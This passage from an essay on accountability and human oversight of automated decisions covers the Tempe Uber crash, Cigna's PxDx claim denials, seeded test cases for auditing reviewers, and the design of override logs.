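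Software can contribute to misplaced blame even before an accident happens. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that a decision aid may weaken its user's sense of responsibility. The user may then feel that the machine made the decision, while everyone else assumes the user made it.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

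According to the NTSB, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It reclassified her several times, including as a vehicle and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it also stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. To avoid false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, so the car warned Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

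Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one.

Vasquez could have braked or steered at any time. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to a television programme on one phone and was checking work messages on another.

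The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the loss of vigilance that comes from overseeing a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of test cars.

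The criminal case dealt with a much smaller part of this. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had real control in the last few seconds and was not watching the road, but had no control over the delay, the disabled braking or the size of the crew. Criminal courts look for an individual's offence, while safety investigators look for anything that could prevent another crash, so some difference between their conclusions is reasonable. But the only person convicted was the one with the least influence over the design.

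The case is also evidence against relying on a name alone. Vasquez knew that she was the only person responsible for watching the road, and a camera was pointing at her. According to the NTSB, Uber's managers could review the recordings but rarely did. In the experiments on shared monitoring, people stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own performance, but Uber's operators had little reason to expect any.

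The decision table for the release monitor would have required a standing acceptance for each of Uber's three design choices, because each weakened or removed a safeguard. A named executive would have had to explain why one operator, with no warning and no emergency braking, was enough. That might not have changed the choices, but it would have given investigators and prosecutors more than one person to examine.

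### Fear of blame and excessive caution

People who expect blame may also refuse risks that are worth taking. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger (1994), participants acted as regulators deciding whether to allow a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Those held accountable for their decision were more reluctant than the others to allow the drug if it was not already on the market, and more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. Tetlock and Mellers list aversion to risk and to ambiguity among the known side effects of accountability.

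Doctors report similar behaviour. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. They found that 93% practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding complicated cases. The restrictions are specific enough to take seriously, although doctors who were angry about insurance costs had a reason to exaggerate. Someone who needs a difficult operation may have trouble finding a surgeon willing to take responsibility for it.

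The drug experiment suggests that fear of blame leads people to favour whatever will happen by default. This is useful when an aircraft is held, since it stays on the ground unless someone acts, but dangerous when a faulty system is already running, since someone must decide to stop it and defend that decision. A manager who fears blame might therefore refuse to release an aircraft but leave a defective monitor in service. A deadline with a safe fallback corrects for this reluctance to stop a faulty system, because the safe option takes effect if nobody decides in time.

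Companies can also punish refusal. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets move people from scrutiny to routine acceptance. So whether signing makes people too cautious or too compliant depends largely on which mistake their employer notices.

### When a name creates responsibility

Supporters of named acceptance argue that a risk can continue for years when nobody owns it, as happened with the helicopter route in Washington and the Osprey's faulty gears. The same argument underlies Britain's use of duty holders. Critics reply that an organisation can make a decision first, then put someone's name on it and blame that person if it goes wrong. The two sides disagree mostly about what comes with being named, so both can be right about different companies.

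The table compares the Tempe operator with what the manager who signs for a held aircraft should have.

| Condition | Operator in Tempe | Manager of the held aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Could take over the car, but could not restore its braking or the second operator | Can keep the aircraft on the ground without anyone's permission |
| Time | Probably enough while watching the road; almost none after the warning | At least 15 minutes before departure |
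| Information | No warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | Sensor readings, the record of similar holds and known weaknesses of the monitor |
| Resources | Alone on a long, monotonous night drive | A mechanic on call and $5,000 for an inspection |
| Protection for honest error | Distraction would fall outside most such protections | No discipline for a reasoned release or refusal that turns out to be wrong |

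If the manager has no authority to refuse the risk, they cannot accept it either, and the signature is false. A manager who lacks time or information is guessing when they sign. Without resources, the manager can refuse but cannot offer an inspection, and will be pressured to give in each time. A company that cannot supply all four should move the decision to someone who has them, even if that person is harder to reach.

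Protection for honest error is more controversial, because it can look like a way to escape responsibility. Aviation has set reasonable limits on it. In the United States, pilots and others can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally does not penalise inadvertent violations reported within ten days, but accidents, crimes and deliberate violations are excluded. European aviation law protects staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but not in cases of gross negligence or wilful violation.

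The invented operator could protect a manager who read the pressure readings and recorded a sensible estimate that turned out to be wrong, but it should not protect one who recorded an inspection that never happened. For cases in between, the psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a similarly qualified person in the same situation might have made the same mistake. In Tempe, investigators asking that question would have looked beyond Vasquez's phone to the long shifts of watching a car that rarely needed help, though this would not necessarily have excused her.

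Accountability can matter even without the threat of punishment. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied how Danish administrative leaders make decisions when they must explain themselves but face no punishment. Outside incentives and the leaders' relationship with the people they answered to both helped explain their decisions. The experiment used hypothetical choices, so it is weaker evidence than a study of real conduct, but it suggests that managers may take a respected safety director's questions seriously even if their jobs are not at stake.

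The operator should also record who controlled the conditions under which the manager decided. If the manager asks for an inspection and no mechanic is available, the form should include that request and the name of the executive who set the night shift's staffing. The manager still answers for releasing the aircraft, but the executive is responsible for making an inspection impossible, and an inquiry after an accident would have to question both.

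## Testing whether sign-offs are judgements or formalities

A year's signed release forms can look the same whether the manager studied each aircraft or approved the requests unread. The approval rate is the easiest figure for an auditor to obtain, but it is of little use in telling which happened.

### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose one reviewer at the invented operator decides whether to release each of the 400 aircraft that the monitor holds in a year, 20 of which have a real fault. A perfect reviewer releases the 380 false alarms and refuses to release the 20 aircraft with real faults. A careless reviewer who never opens the readings and refuses 5% of requests at random also refuses 20 aircraft on average, but only one of them, on average, has a real fault (20 × 0.05 = 1).

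| | Perfect reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 380 (95%) | 380 (95%) |
| Real faults refused | 20 | 1 |
| Faulty aircraft released | 0 | 19 |
| Sound aircraft refused | 0 | 19 |
| Expected fatal accidents | 0 | 0.019 |

With no reviewer, the expected number of accidents would be 0.02, so the careless reviewer has removed a twentieth of the risk while delaying 19 sound aircraft.

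Requiring people to disagree with the machine more often would not help. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Someone could pass that test by disagreeing at random. Green also cites evidence that American judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

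### Planting known faults

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known right answer, placed among real approval requests. If an auditor plants 20 requests for aircraft with known faults, a perfect reviewer would refuse all of them, while a careless one would refuse about one. Anthropic's researchers used this method when they put a dangerous command into each tester's coding session. Airports also use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and reveals the test to the screener afterwards.

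The auditor also has to plant some aircraft that are safe to release, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every fault. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence of a problem among other information, and performance depends on both the faults caught and the false alarms raised. With 20 faulty and 20 sound aircraft, the perfect reviewer refuses all the faulty ones and none of the sound ones, the careless reviewer refuses about one of each, and the reviewer who refuses everything refuses all 40. The file for a sound aircraft must contain enough evidence to justify release, such as a test showing that a sensor had come loose, because otherwise the reviewer would be right to refuse it.

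A test must never be able to send a faulty aircraft into the air. The auditor can copy the readings from an old hold in which a mechanic found a fault, and attach them to an aircraft that a mechanic has just inspected and found sound. The request also carries a hidden code that makes the departure system ignore any approval. If the code fails, the departing aircraft is still safe. The screen shows that the request was a test as soon as the reviewer decides or calls for a mechanic. The copied readings must stay out of the aircraft's maintenance record, and tests should stop while a real request is waiting.

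A reviewer may still mistake a real request for a test and approve it casually, so the operator should tell reviewers to refuse whenever they suspect a test. A mistaken refusal leads to an inspection at most, and the operator will catch anyone who uses suspicion as an excuse to refuse everything, because they will also refuse the planted sound aircraft.

### How many cases are enough

Twenty planted faults will easily distinguish a perfect reviewer from a careless one, but they are too few to prove that a reviewer is very good.

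| Planted faults, all caught | Lowest true catch rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Twenty cases are also too few to rank reviewers of middling ability. Someone who catches 16 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. For someone who catches 48 of 60, the range narrows to roughly 68% to 89%.

The catch rate the operator needs depends on the alternative, which is to inspect all 400 held aircraft for $2 million a year. A reviewer who refuses only the 20 or so faulty ones saves about $1.9 million of that, but each missed fault adds 0.001 expected accidents. If the operator values preventing a death at $13 million, roughly the US Department of Transportation's figure, an accident with 150 people on board costs $1.95 billion, and each missed fault costs $1.95 million. One missed fault a year would therefore cancel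 the saving. The reviewer has to catch more than 19 faults in 20 to be worth having, and would have to catch about 60 planted faults without a miss to demonstrate even a 95% rate.

An operator with 20 real requests a year can't plant 60 faults among them without everyone noticing. It could spread the faults over several years or pool the results of several managers. Pooling shows whether the process works on average, but it can hide one bad manager. For example, if four managers each catch all 12 of their faults and a fifth catches only three of 12, the total is still a respectable 51 out of 60.

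Planted cases probably also make reviewers look better than they are. Adding 20 faulty and 20 sound aircraft to the 400 real holds raises the share of faults from 5% to about 9%, and people tend to catch a larger share of faults when faults are more common. The operator can inflate the results further by choosing obvious faults, warning staff about the test week or discarding failures as technical problems. Someone outside operations should therefore choose the cases and report the result of every one, including any that the operator withdrew.

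### Timestamps and Cigna's claim denials

Seeded cases must be prepared in advance, but timestamps may already exist for decisions made years ago. The best-known example of what timestamps can show comes from the American health insurer Cigna.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna review process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the billed test or treatment. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials at a time took about ten seconds.

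At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. An auditor could have become suspicious even without timestamps, because one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so even a doctor who spent eight hours a day only on denials would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna (2023) disputed this account, saying that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that patients were not denied care because the review came after treatment. On an undated fact page, Cigna added that it used the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically paid 94% of the claims reviewed, and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025),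 the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The 94% approval rate doesn't measure how carefully doctors considered the claims that the software did not pay. Cigna's better argument is that the task is simple. Comparing two codes takes little time, and the medical judgement may already have gone into the coverage policy. If so, the accurate record would be a standing approval of the policy, signed once by whoever was responsible for it, because a doctor's signature on each denial letter implies a separate judgement about each patient.

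Later corrections would have revealed few mistakes, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. When one patient challenged the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An auditor could have used the scorecards Cigna sent its medical directors every month, which counted the PxDx cases they had handled but didn't measure their accuracy.

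Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. The patients' health plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not keep this promise by having an algorithm decide and a director who merely "pushes the button". He also accepted that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm.

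A judge has to assume at this stage that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure. The judge did look at evidence on one point, and it showed that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three could not sue over its use.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff on 12 August 2026, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed 12 days later, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure was still an allegation.

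Timestamps are better evidence that a manager rushed a decision than that the manager considered it carefully. If the release monitor's approval form takes about 15 minutes to complete, a manager who finishes it in 40 seconds has not read it, but one who takes 15 minutes may have spent the time on something else. An average can also hide a few careful decisions among hundreds of hasty ones. The auditor should look at the time for each decision, which readings the manager opened, and whether difficult cases took longer than easy ones.

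### Other evidence in ordinary decisions

Inspections after release show most directly whether the reviewer's judgement made a difference. If it made none, about 5% of released aircraft will have faults, the same rate as among all held aircraft. Mechanics would find 19 faults in the careless reviewer's 380 released aircraft and none in the perfect reviewer's. With only 20 releases a year, however, a reviewer who approves at random has a 36% chance of releasing no faulty aircraft in the first year. That chance falls below 5% only after about 60 releases, or three years.

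An auditor can also have two reviewers decide the same requests separately. Counting the requests that both refused is more informative than measuring their overall agreement, because two people who each refuse 5% at random would still agree on 90.5% of requests. Out of 400 requests, those two would both refuse about one, while two perfect reviewers with the same refusal rate would both refuse 20.

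Copied reasons are a warning sign, but sometimes the same reason applies to several aircraft, for example if one software update caused all their alarms. The auditor can give a colleague a written reason and five files, and ask which file the reason belongs to. "Low risk, will monitor" would fit all five, so the colleague would be right only one time in five.

Conditions attached to a sign-off also suggest that someone thought about the risk. A manager who releases an aircraft only for a route close to other airports has probably considered what happens if the pump fails.

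The auditor should follow each refusal until the aircraft leaves. If a dispatcher resubmits the request and a manager approves it an hour later with no new evidence, the refusal only delayed the approval. The auditor can also compare the refusal rate on ordinary days with the rate for the last flights before a holiday. Faults are no less common before a holiday, so a lower refusal rate then would suggest that the timetable is influencing the decisions.

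People can game all of these measures once they know about them.

| Measure | How to game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Leave the form open before approving | See which readings the manager opened |
| Written reasons | Ask an AI system to reword a stock reason | Compare each stated fact with the aircraft's data |
| Agreement between reviewers | Discuss the case first | Record both answers before showing either |
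| Conditions | Add the same harmless condition every time | Ask whether it changed the flight and whether the crew followed it |
| Refusals under pressure | Apply the pressure by telephone before anyone files a request | Count withdrawn requests and interview dispatchers |
| Faults after release | Skip the inspection or record "no fault found" | Have mechanics inspect without knowing which aircraft were overrides |

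The auditor can make gaming harder by choosing which measures to use only after the period under review has ended.

### Green's case for evidence first

An audit can find that a sign-off has failed, but only after the system has run for months on the assumption that the sign-off worked. Green objects to that assumption. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence contradicts their premise that people can provide the oversight required. He argues that such policies are worse than useless because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and shift the blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it.

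One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Another is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score, but Green points out that a score that can't change any decision has no purpose.

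He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show by experiment that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The experiments would start with members of the public, then move to the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would have to keep monitoring the overseers.

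At the invented operator, managers would therefore get no release button until they had passed a trial with seeded cases. Until then, mechanics would inspect every held aircraft.

Better design might make oversight work. Green accepts that nobody yet knows how much oversight could improve, and he thinks having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice is promising. But he argues that effective oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. This concern is serious for facial recognition and much less so for fuel pumps.

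Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, share his worry about an illusion of control, but argue that oversight need not depend on one person at the moment of decision. Other people can look for patterns over weeks and have the system redesigned, and compliance staff can enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also tried a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between two overseers. The template can evidently help find gaps on paper, but the exercise did not measure harm, so it does not meet Green's demand for evidence.

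A more practical objection is that trials take time, and people have to live with the existing system's errors in the meantime. Trials may also predict everyday behaviour poorly, since managers who know they are in a trial will concentrate more. Waiting is easy to justify for the release monitor because inspection is a safe alternative. A hospital that is short of specialists may have no safe alternative, but it could start with a small group of patients and have a specialist recheck every decision.

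### The override log

These checks only work if the log contains every override, so an auditor should begin by comparing it with the departure system. Every held aircraft should have a completed inspection, a signed override or a hold still in force. If the monitor held 400 aircraft and the records account for 391, the auditor needs to find out what happened to the other nine.

| Log entry | Contents | Who or what supplies it |
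|---|---|---|
| Request | Aircraft, flight, exact action, requester and time | Departure system |
| Block | Monitor version, reason for the hold and sensor readings | Monitor and aircraft data system |
| Screen | A copy of what the signer saw, and when they opened each item | Approval software |
| Judgement | First estimate, key assumption, decision and reason | Signer |
| Authority | Signer's name and post, risk rating and the matrix used | Approval software |
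| Other views | Reviewer's comments, objections and the signer's replies | Each person consulted |
| Conditions | Limits on the flight, expiry and who must carry them out | Signer |
| History | Earlier refusals, resubmissions and calls from superiors | Approval software and signer |
| Outcome | What the mechanic found and whether the crew met the conditions | Mechanic and crew |

Nobody should be able to edit an entry after the decision. Corrections should appear as new entries, and someone outside operations should receive a copy every day. The list of seeded cases belongs in a separate file that signers cannot open.

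The director of safety, the independent reviewer, auditors and accident investigators should be able to read the whole log. The captain should see the flight's entry before departure, and signers should be able to see their own. The monitor's supplier needs the readings and outcomes to correct false alarms, but not the names. Mechanics and crews can learn from summaries without names. Wider access would make the entries less useful, because managers who expect colleagues or lawyers to search the log for someone to blame will write as little as possible. The operator could still publish yearly totals, much as federal agencies must publish summaries of their AI waivers.

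The log should go to a reviewer from outside the company if a mechanic finds a real fault in a released aircraft, a release follows a refusal without new evidence, an entry is missing, or someone tries to alter the log. Poor results on seeded cases should also trigger a review, but the threshold should allow for good managers sometimes missing one. If the operator sets it at four or more misses in 20, a manager who catches 95% of faults has less than a 2% chance of triggering a review, while one who catches 70% has about an 89% chance.

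Employees should also be able to request a review themselves. Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a similar channel for the military in a draft of the US defence act for 2027, which was still a proposal in June 2026. Staff and contractors could report incidents in which an AI system caused harm or operated outside approved guardrails. This might cover an override that let an AI agent cross a limit. Under the draft, a good-faith report could not by itself lead to adverse action on a contract. This protection is fairly weak because a customer could find another reason to drop the contractor.

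The outside reviewer needs the power to suspend a manager's authority to sign. Until the review is over, requests should go to another authorised signer, or mechanics should inspect the aircraft.
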